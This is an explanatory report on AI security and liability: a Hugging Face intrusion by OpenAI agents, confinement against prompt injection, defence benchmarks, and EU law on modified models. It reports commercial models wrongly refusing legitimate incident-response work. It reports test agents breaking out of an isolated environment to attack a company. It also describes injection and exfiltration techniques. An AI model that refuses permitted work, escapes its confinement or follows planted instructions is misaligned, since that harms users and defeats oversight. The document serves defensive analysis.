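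The staff had first tried commercial models on their providers' servers, but the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Fable's safeguards block cybersecurity tasks or pass them to a less powerful model.

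These refusals were wrongful because the work was legitimate. A classifier that recognised attack code more accurately wouldn't have helped, since the investigators were sending attack code.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Its later report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), also covers this work, and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the report's summary. Open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular, helped the investigators decipher most of the encrypted code the agents had used.

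Self-hosting solved the refusal problem and also kept the log inside the company. The log contained references to stolen credentials, and sending them to an outside provider during the break-in would have given them another place to leak from. But the first disclosure gives no refusal counts and no error rate for GLM-5.2's analysis. It shows that the model was useful in an emergency, but not that it was as accurate as Opus or Fable would have been.

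In exchange, Hugging Face gave up the provider's filters and misuse monitoring. GLM-5.2 had never refused the exploit-writing tasks in CAISI's tests, and that permissiveness would help a malicious employee as well as an investigator. The trade seems reasonable for a small security team whose members know each other.

Attack logs can also be risky for a model to read, because the attacker wrote much of the text in them. An attacker who expects an AI investigator could plant instructions for it, such as an order to ignore certain events. The safest arrangement would be to give the model a copy of the log and no network connection. Hugging Face didn't describe its agents' permissions in its first disclosure, but it reported that the intruder had reached several internal clusters. A company in the same position would also need to run the model on a machine that it knows to be clean.

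In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng, who founded the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes the incident as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. A closed model had carried out the attack, other closed models had refused to help with the defence, and an open model had done that work instead. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, he writes that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also refused his own team's security requests.

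Ng is right about the refusals, but the attack is poor evidence against closed models with guardrails. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that it had disabled certain safeguards for the test, and that the safeguards in its products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Attackers can also run GLM-5.2 as freely as Hugging Face did. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

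Providers could reduce wrongful refusals by checking who the customer is. Anthropic gave about 200 organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, before it released the more restricted Fable. A company would need to have that approval, or a downloaded model ready to run, before an attack began. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published on Hugging Face's site four days after the disclosure, gives instructions for preparing a downloaded model. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in more companies running open models, but the advice to prepare before an emergency is sound.

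### How confinement works when the model is fooled

In the earlier example, a hospital assistant summarises a referral letter containing a hidden instruction to email out the patient's record. A filter is meant to stop the model from following that instruction. Confinement limits what the model can do if it follows the instruction anyway, on the assumption that some hidden instructions will succeed.

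1. The hospital gives the assistant read-only access to one patient's record for the length of the task. A fooled model then can't change a prescription or collect other patients' records. The database enforces the limit, so no wording in the letter can override it.

2. A firewall blocks every connection except the one to the record system. The model can still write the email, but it has no way to send it. The hospital also has to stop the assistant's answers from loading web images. Otherwise the model could put patient data into an image's web address, and the doctor's browser would send that data out when it fetched the image.

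3. The software separates trusted instructions from untrusted text. A planning model sees only the doctor's request and fixes the list of steps before anything opens the letter. A second model reads the letter but has no tools, and can return only set fields such as a date, a drug and a dose. Ordinary code checks the format of each field. The hidden instruction might corrupt a value, but it can't add "send an email" to the list of steps.

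4. Before the system changes a record or sends anything, a person has to approve it. The screen should show the actual recipient and the full message, because a fooled model could describe them falsely.

A little arithmetic shows why removing a permission is better than reviewing its use. Let *p* be the chance that a hostile letter fools the model, and *q* the chance that the harmful action then goes through. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* letters is

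1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*

If each hostile letter has a 5% chance of fooling the model (*p*) and nothing stops the resulting action (*q* = 1), a hundred such letters are 99% likely to cause at least one leak. A reviewer who catches nine in ten bad actions lowers *q* to 0.1 and the chance of a leak to about 39%. If the assistant has no way to send data out, *q* is zero for that kind of leak, however often a letter fools the model.

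A confined model can still write something false. The hidden instruction might cause it to leave a penicillin allergy out of the summary, which read-only access wouldn't prevent. The doctor would have to compare the summary with the letter, which is easier if each statement links to the sentence it came from.

### What the defences cost in completed tasks

Researchers often test these defences with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They measure how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it completes the attacker's. In the original paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), the most effective defence was a simple form of confinement called tool filtering. The agent chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside data, and the software removes the rest. Tool filtering lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%, but it can't help much when the user's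 task requires the same tool as the attack, such as email.

Filters have also scored well on AgentDojo. *PromptArmor* (2025) uses a separate language model to find planted instructions and remove them. Attacks succeeded 54.5% of the time against the undefended agent, and never when GPT-4.1 did the filtering. Repeating the user's request after each tool call lowered the attack success rate to 29.9%. It also raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 64.3% to 76.4%, so a defence can make an agent more useful by keeping it on task. But the AgentDojo researchers had warned that an attacker could get around this defence by telling the agent to ignore later instructions.

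*AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences against attacks that adapt to them. On a second benchmark, AgentDyn, it compared detectors, which look for hostile text, with system designs that restrict the agent's actions. One such design, DRIFT, plans the permitted steps in advance and checks later actions against the plan. Each cell below shows the GPT-4o-mini result first and the Gemini 2.5 Flash result second.

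| Defence | User tasks completed with no attack | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% / 36.7% | – | – |
| PIGuard (detector) | 25.0% / 5.0% | 6.6% / 6.8% | 14.8% / 13.4% |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 1.7% / 1.7% | 8.2% / 6.4% | 19.1% / 8.6% |
| DRIFT (restricts actions) | 18.3% / 18.3% | 3.6% / 2.9% | 7.7% / 5.9% |

DRIFT resisted attacks best of the three defences in the table, but with it GPT-4o-mini failed about 60% of the tasks it could otherwise complete, and Gemini failed half. Making the attacks adaptive also roughly doubled their success rate against DRIFT, so restricting actions in this way reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

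Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions, resisted the adaptive attacks better. It had kept agents useful on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn both models completed fewer than 7% of their tasks with it. Its security score is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that can do so little is also unlikely to carry out an attacker's instructions. One other defence, ROPE, resisted the attacks without a substantial loss of completed tasks. This suggests that a defence can work without making agents much less useful, though ROPE's result would need to be repeated with newer models and on real work.

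Permissions might block less legitimate work in a hospital than these figures suggest. In the benchmarks, one agent does many kinds of tasks, so its permissions have to suit all of them. An assistant that only summarises letters needs one short set of permissions, and staff can adjust them until it can handle ordinary letters.

The benchmarks have flaws as well. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack text has replaced the information on the bill, so no defence could complete the task. In the paper's tests of GPT-4o on the original AgentDojo, an injection detector cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 60.9% to 32.0%. Impossible tasks lower both figures but can't explain the gap between them, which suggests that the detector also blocked useful text.

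An institution that holds the weights can also train the model to prioritize its operator's instructions. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) did this with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. On AgentDojo's easiest tasks, attack success fell from 4.2% to 0.9%, and the share of user tasks completed rose from 24.9% to 31.8%. A further round of training brought attack success to zero but reduced completed tasks to 28.2%. The percentages are consistent with 330 attempts, so the true attack success rate after that round could still be as high as about 0.9%. The original model completed only a quarter of its users' tasks, and a more capable model might also be better at carrying out an attacker's instructions. This training works best in addition to confinement, because it makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't limit what the model can do when one does.

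### Where confinement fails

Permissions limit what a model can do, but in an open-ended chat with the public, the answer itself can cause harm. If a hospital's public chatbot tells someone with chest pain to wait until Monday, a firewall or read-only login won't help, and nobody approves the answer before the patient reads it.

*Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* describes a 57-year-old woman with recurring stomach pain who exchanged more than 100 rounds of messages with DeepSeek after several doctors found no clear cause. The model suggested somatic symptom disorder, which involves excessive worry about physical symptoms, and this led to a psychiatric referral. The suggestion may have helped her, but one case can't show how often such conversations go wrong, for example by leading someone with an undiagnosed tumour to believe the cause is psychological.

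The risk is greatest for people least able to question an answer, such as a frightened parent or someone considering suicide. A hospital can restrict the chatbot to appointments and preparation for scans, and pass anything else to a nurse. But software then has to identify which messages to pass on, and it will miss some and flag others wrongly, as ordinary filters do. A menu of fixed choices would be safer, but patients could no longer describe their problem in their own words.

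Agents that need wide permissions are also hard to confine. A programming agent may have to run code, install software and read many files, and an attacker can exploit each of those permissions. The break-in at Hugging Face began in what OpenAI had set up as an isolated test environment. Forlini reports that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI concluded that security controls need to be robust and independent of one another, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all.

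A model that summarises letters doesn't need to install software, so a hospital can block it from doing so. A software company can't do the same for its programming agent. It can split the work among several agents with narrower permissions, keep passwords and customer data off the agents' machines, and require a person to approve each release. But the more useful work it wants an agent to do without interruption, the more it has to rely on the model's own behaviour.

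## European law on who answers for a modified model

A host that retrains a model, or a hospital that connects one to patient files, may also become legally responsible for it. In the European Union, this depends largely on two laws. The AI Act sets duties that companies must meet before any harm occurs, and regulators enforce them with fines. The Product Liability Directive determines who must compensate people harmed by a defective product. The two laws use different tests, so a company that changes a model too little to count as its provider under the AI Act may still have to pay for harm the model causes.

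### Who has which duties

The AI Act distinguishes models, such as Kimi K3, from systems, such as an assistant built on Kimi K3 with an interface, filters and tools.

The model provider is normally the company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then, such as R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules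 and transparency requirements* (2026).

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from providing the documentation and appointing the representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. A hospital that builds on such a model therefore can't count on getting the information that other developers owe their customers. The exemption requires a licence that lets anyone use the model freely, and it doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Kimi K3's licence probably fails the licence condition, because large commercial hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

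The system provider is the company that sells a system, or puts it into use, under its own name. Most systems face light rules, such as a duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. High-risk systems need risk management, logging, human oversight and evidence of accuracy and security. A hospital that uses somebody else's system is a deployer. If the system is high-risk, the hospital must follow the provider's instructions, have competent staff oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

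A host that serves an unmodified copy of a model usually isn't the model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads a model to someone else's repository remains its provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU becomes the model's provider instead.

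### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk after the change. It also takes over those duties if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk.

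Suppose a hospital in Lisbon buys a general assistant to summarise discharge notes, then adapts it to rank patients in the emergency department. The AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so the hospital would become the provider even if it didn't change the model's weights, and a new system prompt might be enough. The original seller would have to give the hospital the information it needs to comply, unless the seller had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

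These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the leasing federation Leaseurope. The law firm Cooley identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and says it took effect on 27 July. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among the stand-alone uses affected.

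### The one-third rule and DeepSeek-R1

The AI Act doesn't specify how much a company must change a general-purpose model to become its provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission proposes a rough threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. A company that uses more than that to modify the model takes on a provider's duties, but only for the modification. For example, its training summary would cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess that risk.

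A common estimate of training compute is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. One third of that is 1.1 × 10^24. R1's own reinforcement learning would raise the threshold a little further.

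Microsoft retuned R1 on about 460,000 examples. If each example had 2,000 tokens and was used once, the retuning took about 2 × 10^20 operations, less than one five-thousandth of the threshold. Microsoft would have needed around 2.5 billion such examples to reach it. The AI Act also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, but even if R1 had written ten answers to every prompt, the total would be only about 9 × 10^20 operations.

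Cursor is well over the line with both models it built on Kimi K2.5.

| Modification | Compute relative to the original model | Compute relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Retuning R1 on 460,000 examples | about 1/16,000 | about 1/5,400 |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | about 3 times | about 9 times |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | nearly 6 times | about 17 times |

Cursor's Composer 2 might even count as a model with systemic risk. If the Commission adds Moonshot's training to Cursor's, Composer 2 would pass 10^25 operations provided that Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10^24 to train. The earlier Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, took about 3 × 10^24.

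A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original compute has to use a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. For a model like R1, the fixed threshold would be about 33 times lower than the ordinary one, so companies that modify a model benefit when its developer publishes its training figures. The R1 retuning would still be far below even the fixed threshold.

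The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, so few companies will want to ignore them.

### What a compute test misses

A small amount of training can greatly change a model, as the cheap removal of a Zhipu model's refusals showed. It can also make a model more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study of techniques for improving finished models. Most of the techniques helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. A company could therefore make a model much more capable with a small fraction of the compute that would make it the provider.

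Other changes use no training compute. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves outdated manuals, which endangers workers. The company that connected the manuals caused the danger, but it didn't train anything. The Act can still cover that company as the provider of a system, though the demanding rules apply only if the system is high-risk.

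The test can also cover harmless changes. If a company trained a model to write better Portuguese, using half as much compute as the original training, it would exceed the threshold even if the model became no more dangerous.

The European Commission chose compute because it is fairly easy to estimate and because a relative threshold treats large and small models alike. The guidelines describe the one-third figure as only an indication of the underlying test, which is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. On that wording, a company that used little compute to remove the refusals of a very capable model might become its provider. But the Commission's FAQ presents the one-third figure as the rule itself, so a company that reads only the FAQ could wrongly conclude that it has nothing to consider.

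It is unclear who should document modifications below the threshold. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, concludes that the duty seems to stay with the original provider, except perhaps when the modifier releases the model under its own name. That would be odd for open weights, since DeepSeek cannot know what thousands of companies have done to R1. Orrick suggests that developers use contracts to require reports and allow audits, but an open model with such terms could lose its exemption as free and open-source. It is also unclear from the guidelines whether several small modifications count together toward the threshold, so Orrick advises companies to keep a running total.

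Hacker and Holweg would judge a modification both by its compute and by whether it creates or increases a risk. This would work better for safety, but a company would need to test its model before it knew its own legal status. For example, Microsoft's test of harmful requests was too small to show whether Perplexity's retraining had made R1 riskier, so Perplexity would have needed a larger one. Such testing would be a real burden for a small company, though a careful company should do it anyway.

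### Who pays for harm

The Commission says its guidelines don't apply to liability law, so the one-third rule doesn't protect a company from a lawsuit. Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive counts software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud.

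The EU Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Older rules still apply to products already on the market before that date. The directive's original text set the date a day later, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains, but a correction changed it.

Suppose a software firm in Madrid builds a dosing assistant on a free DeepSeek model and sells it to the Lisbon hospital. The model suggests a wrong dose, and a patient is injured. The firm is the manufacturer because it sells the product under its own name. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, and heise online's *Update for liability law* reports that Germany's bill does the same. But a firm that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. The patient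 can therefore claim compensation from the Madrid firm even if the defect was already in DeepSeek's weights.

It is less clear whether the patient could also claim from DeepSeek. DeepSeek gives its weights away, but it also sells access to the same models, so a court could decide that the release was part of its business. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also makes the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative liable. A European host that downloads Chinese weights and sells access to them looks something like an importer, but the courts have yet to decide whether it legally is one.

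A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then puts it on the market, also counts as a manufacturer. If product safety rules don't define a substantial modification, a change qualifies under the directive if it altered the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer hadn't foreseen, and created a hazard or increased the risk. Because this test is based on danger rather than compute, a few hours of fine-tuning could meet it.

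Hacker and Holweg want the two laws to use one definition, so that any company that becomes a model's provider also becomes its manufacturer. They propose their own risk-based test for both. A shared definition would be simpler for companies, but using the one-third rule for both laws would be bad for patients, because almost no retuning would meet it.

The directive gives modifiers a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. A garage that replaces a car's brakes can show that it never touched the airbag. Fine-tuning doesn't have a clear boundary like this, so a company that retuned R1 for better summaries would struggle to prove that it hadn't changed the model's dosing advice. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model for comparison. If both versions give the same wrong dose equally often over many tries, the retuning probably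 didn't cause the error.

Patients would face a similar problem proving what went wrong inside a network with hundreds of billions of parameters. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) explains that courts may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. A host's safety tests could then help its defence, or show that it knew about a fault and did nothing.

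The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out this exclusion when discussing companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, and notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear such losses. Someone whose agent sends money to a fraudster would have to rely on a contract or on national law.

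The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026, while the centre-right said that the AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the liability gap with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, including how hard it is to divide responsibility among the companies in a chain.

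### How far member states have got

The Product Liability Directive doesn't apply directly, so each country has to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Many were well behind in August. Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts and seven that had taken only initial steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. If Portugal misses the deadline, the patient in Lisbon may have to rely on the old Portuguese rules and ask the court to interpret them in line with the directive as far as possible. Germany's bill was further along, and McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* gives 9 December as the new law's intended start date.

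National laws will also differ. Germany and at least eight other countries are keeping a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. A host might use it if a model contained a hidden trigger that no known scanner could find. Finland's draft has no such defence. Denmark plans to make distributors liable unless they can show that they weren't negligent, and they could also be liable for negligence earlier in the supply chain. A Danish host that only passed on a model might need to show what checks it had made.

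### What hosts promise in their contracts

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which provides the model "as is" and disclaims all warranties and liability. A host that pays damages for a fault in R1 would therefore have little chance of recovering the money from DeepSeek through a contract claim.

Amazon and Microsoft promise to defend customers against certain intellectual property lawsuits, but these promises don't cover safety failures such as a model giving the wrong dose. Amazon's 2025 service terms covered the output of its own models, such as Nova and Titan. It supplies other companies' models on Bedrock as third-party content under their makers' licences, and its standard customer agreement gives no warranty for such content. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, announced in 2023, covers its Copilot products and OpenAI's models on Azure if customers keep the required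 safeguards on. A company that rents DeepSeek from either host should check whether its current contract includes anything similar.

Contracts can't take away an injured person's rights under the directive and only determine which company ultimately pays. The Madrid firm could therefore ask its host to share the cost of injury claims, announce changes to the model and preserve the records the firm would need in court. Reed Smith also advises companies to agree on who is responsible for safety updates, because a manufacturer can be liable for failing to provide them.

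The United States has no federal equivalent of either European law. States set most product liability law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed, including one against Google as a component supplier. California has since barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that it caused the harm autonomously. So an American host that retunes a model, like a European one, can't assume that the original developer will be liable instead, but it has less guidance on when it will be liable itself.

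### The case for and against rules on downstream companies

Buytaert (2026) argues in *Responsibility follows control* that open weights divide control among several companies and that each should answer for its own decisions. The developer decides how to train and test the model, and whether to release it. The company that builds a product decides which data and tools the model can use, and whether a person must approve its actions. Buytaert, who created the open-source publishing software Drupal, compares this to road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars each have duties.

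This approach fits the evidence on confinement well. A Lisbon hospital can limit what its assistant may do with patient records, but DeepSeek can't. It works less well for faults that only the developer can prevent. Williams and colleagues point out that downstream companies may know little about how the underlying model was made, while upstream developers can't predict every modification. They expect regulators will need to require upstream developers to reduce the risks from later modifications, and that rules for some downstream companies may also be justified.

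If regulators put duties only on downstream companies, upstream developers may also do less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with an economic model of two companies. An upstream developer brings a product to safety level *a*. A downstream company then raises it to *b*, and the two share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue equals *b*, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the upstream developer's share of revenue is δ, the profits are

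upstream: δ*b* − *a*²

downstream: (1 − δ)*b* − (*b* − *a*)²

If the two companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, bringing it to 0.50, and each earns 0.1875. The upstream developer invests because the downstream company will add 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives, so any safety the developer adds makes the final product safer and more valuable.

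Suppose a regulator requires the downstream company to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. If the upstream developer contributes nothing, the downstream company has to supply all 0.49. It still makes a tiny profit (0.0049), so it stays in business. The upstream developer earns 0.245, more than before, without spending anything. It has no reason to contribute because the minimum guarantees it a nearly finished product. The product ends up at 0.49, slightly less safe than with no rule.

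The loss in this example is small, but it can be larger. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 cuts it by about a quarter. A minimum of 0.50 or more can't lower safety, because a product that meets it is at least as safe as the unregulated one. Rules for both companies can do better still, because each would like to invest more but can't trust the other to do its part. If the upstream developer must reach 0.5 and the downstream company must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25.

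Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs take this form and safety is the only quality that matters, some weak downstream rule backfires for any split that gives both companies a share. They also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which companies also invest in performance, and found the same effect when the minimum was just below the unregulated level.

The model makes the strong assumptions that safety is a single quantity everyone can measure, that customers pay for it, and that either company can supply it. Real safety work is less interchangeable, since a downstream company can add a filter but can't easily undo the effects of dangerous training data. Laufer's own summary in Fast Company Middle East, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, says the model doesn't measure any existing law or show whether liability works better than audits.

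The assumption about shared revenue matters most for open weights. DeepSeek earns nothing when a hospital downloads R1, so its share is zero. In the economic model, a developer with no share doesn't invest in safety even without regulation, so a downstream rule has no investment to discourage. By the same formulas, the largest possible loss of safety grows with the developer's share, from about 5% when it gets a tenth of the revenue to 25% when it gets half. The warning is therefore more relevant to Kimi K3, for which Moonshot was negotiating a share of hosts' revenue, than to R1, which DeepSeek gives away.

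DeepSeek has other reasons to invest in safety, such as its reputation and its paying customers. But if those aren't enough, making hospitals and hosts liable won't add much pressure, because the MIT licence prevents them from passing the cost back to DeepSeek. A duty on DeepSeek itself would have to apply before it releases the weights, while it can still change what everyone will download.

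## How chemical formulators and drug compounders take on responsibility

The EU's rules for modified AI models are new and courts have hardly begun to apply them, but other industries have dealt with a similar problem for longer. A paint maker buys solvents from a chemical plant, mixes them and sells the paint to people who never deal with the plant. A compounding pharmacy prepares medicines from ingredients that another company made. In both trades, lawmakers and courts have had to decide what the company in the middle must check, what it must tell its customers and who pays when something goes wrong.

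### Chemicals in the European Union

The REACH Regulation, in force since 2007, covers the registration and safe use of chemicals, and the CLP Regulation covers their classification, labelling and packaging. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) helps run both. Its *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2013) explains what downstream users must do under REACH. These users include formulators, the companies that mix chemicals into products such as paint and detergent.

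The work starts with manufacturers and importers. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety information. From ten tonnes, it must also assess the hazards. If the substance is hazardous enough, the assessment must show how people can use it safely, for example with a certain kind of ventilation. These conditions make up an exposure scenario, which the company sends to business customers with the safety data sheet, a document describing the hazards and precautions.

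A formulator has to compare the exposure scenario with how it and its customers use the substance. If the two match, it records that and carries on. If they don't, it has twelve months to act. It can ask the supplier to assess the new use, change its own process to fit the scenario, switch to a different substance or process, or find another supplier whose scenario covers the use. Otherwise, it must write its own chemical safety report.

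The supplier can decline to support a use it considers unsafe, but it must give its reasons in writing to the customer and ECHA. Under Article 37 of REACH (reachonline.eu, *Downstream users*), a customer that goes ahead anyway generally has to write the safety report itself. A customer that uses less than a tonne a year needn't write the report but still has to control the risks. A formulator that learns of a new hazard, or finds that the recommended precautions don't work, must tell its supplier without delay.

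Under the CLP Regulation, a downstream user such as a formulator may reuse a supplier's classification only if it doesn't change the composition, according to reachonline.eu's *General obligations to classify, label and package*. If it does, it must work out the hazards of the new mixture and label it accordingly. *Roles and Duties*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, adds that companies must re-evaluate a classification when new data appear, and keep the information behind it for at least ten years after the last sale.

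A paint maker that changes its recipe by a few per cent has to check its classification again, even if the result is the same. The AI Act has no equivalent check for models, because the European Commission's one-third rule excludes most small changes.

### Calculating the toxicity of a mixture

Checking the classification doesn't always require new tests. If a formulator has test results for the whole mixture, it uses those. If not, it can sometimes rely on results for a similar mixture, or calculate the hazard from the ingredients. For acute toxicity, the harm from a single dose or a brief exposure, reachonline.eu's *Criteria for classification of mixtures as acutely toxic* sets out the method. The formula is

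100 / ATEmix = the sum, over all relevant ingredients, of *C*ᵢ / ATEᵢ

Here *C*ᵢ is the percentage of ingredient *i* in the mixture, and ATEᵢ is the ingredient's acute toxicity estimate. For swallowed substances, this is roughly the dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that would kill half of the test animals given it, so a lower number means a more toxic substance. Oral category 3 runs from 50 to 300 mg/kg, and the less severe category 4 runs from 300 to 2,000 mg/kg.

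Suppose a cleaning product contains 20% of an ingredient with an estimate of 100 mg/kg, and the rest is water. The sum is 20/100, or 0.2, so ATEmix is 100/0.2, or 500 mg/kg. This puts the product in category 4, while the pure ingredient is in category 3. The product's estimate is five times higher because a person would have to swallow five times as much of it to get the same dose of the ingredient.

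The formulator can also run the calculation backwards to find how much of the ingredient it can use. The product stays in category 3 if the ingredient makes up a third or more of the mixture. It falls into category 4 if the ingredient makes up between 5% and a third, and drops out of the oral toxicity categories below 5%.

Two ingredients can push a mixture into a worse category than either would alone. If the formulator replaces most of the water with a second ingredient that has an acute toxicity estimate of 400 mg/kg and makes up 60% of the product, the sum becomes 0.2 + 0.15, or 0.35. ATEmix is then about 286, which is category 3. Either ingredient diluted by itself to the same concentration would have been in category 4.

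The rules also cover ingredients of unknown toxicity. If such an ingredient makes up at least 1% of the mixture, the label must state what percentage is unknown. If more than 10% is unknown, the formulator replaces the 100 in the formula with the percentage that is known. A product with 20% of the original ingredient, 50% of an untested ingredient and 30% water would have an estimate of 50/0.2, or 250 mg/kg, and go back up to category 3. In effect, the correction assumes that the untested part is as toxic as the rest.

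The formula covers only acute toxicity and doesn't account for reactions between ingredients. Bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner give off chlorine gas when they mix, and averaging their toxicities would not predict that.

Many companies also get the paperwork wrong. ECHA's *44 % of hazardous mixtures not compliant with classification and labelling obligations* (2019) describes a project in which inspectors in 29 countries checked 3,391 mixtures. They found that 44% broke at least one rule and 17% had the wrong classification. Textination's *Compliance of safety data sheets* (2024) reports that in a later project, 35% of more than 2,500 safety data sheets did not comply, although compliance had improved since earlier projects. EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026) reports that a third of the substances checked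 in mixtures lacked a REACH registration. Those checks targeted imports, so the share across the whole market may be lower.

### Webb v. Special Electric

In the United States, companies that sell a hazardous product generally have a duty to warn people about it. A company that supplies a raw material may not know who will use the finished product, so courts sometimes let it rely on its customer to pass on the warning. The California Supreme Court adopted this rule, known as the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), although the supplier in that case lost.

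In the 1970s, Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the largest American maker of asbestos products. The asbestos went straight from a South African mine to Johns-Manville's factories, and Special Electric earned a commission without handling it. One factory made cement pipe. The pipe's recipe didn't include crocidolite, but traces got in because the factory recycled scraps of other products.

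William Webb, a warehouse worker and driver, handled the pipe between 1969 and 1979. It left a dusty residue and carried no warning. In 2011, doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by inhaling asbestos fibres. A jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and 33% to others. Special Electric had argued that it didn't need to warn a customer as expert as Johns-Manville, and the trial judge threw out the verdict against it. The Supreme Court disagreed with the judge.

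The rule it adopted requires a supplier to prove that it adequately warned its customer, or knew that the customer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. The supplier must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the customer to warn the people who would come into contact with the product. Whether that reliance was reasonable depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the customer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could have warned people directly.

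Special Electric had problems with both parts of this defence. The evidence conflicted on whether it had consistently warned Johns-Manville. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but the trial record did not establish that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other kinds. At least one salesman had told customers that crocidolite was safer. There was no evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn people like Webb, and a former employee testified that Johns-Manville had failed to warn its own workers until the mid-1970s. Special Electric had also never put the defence to the jury.

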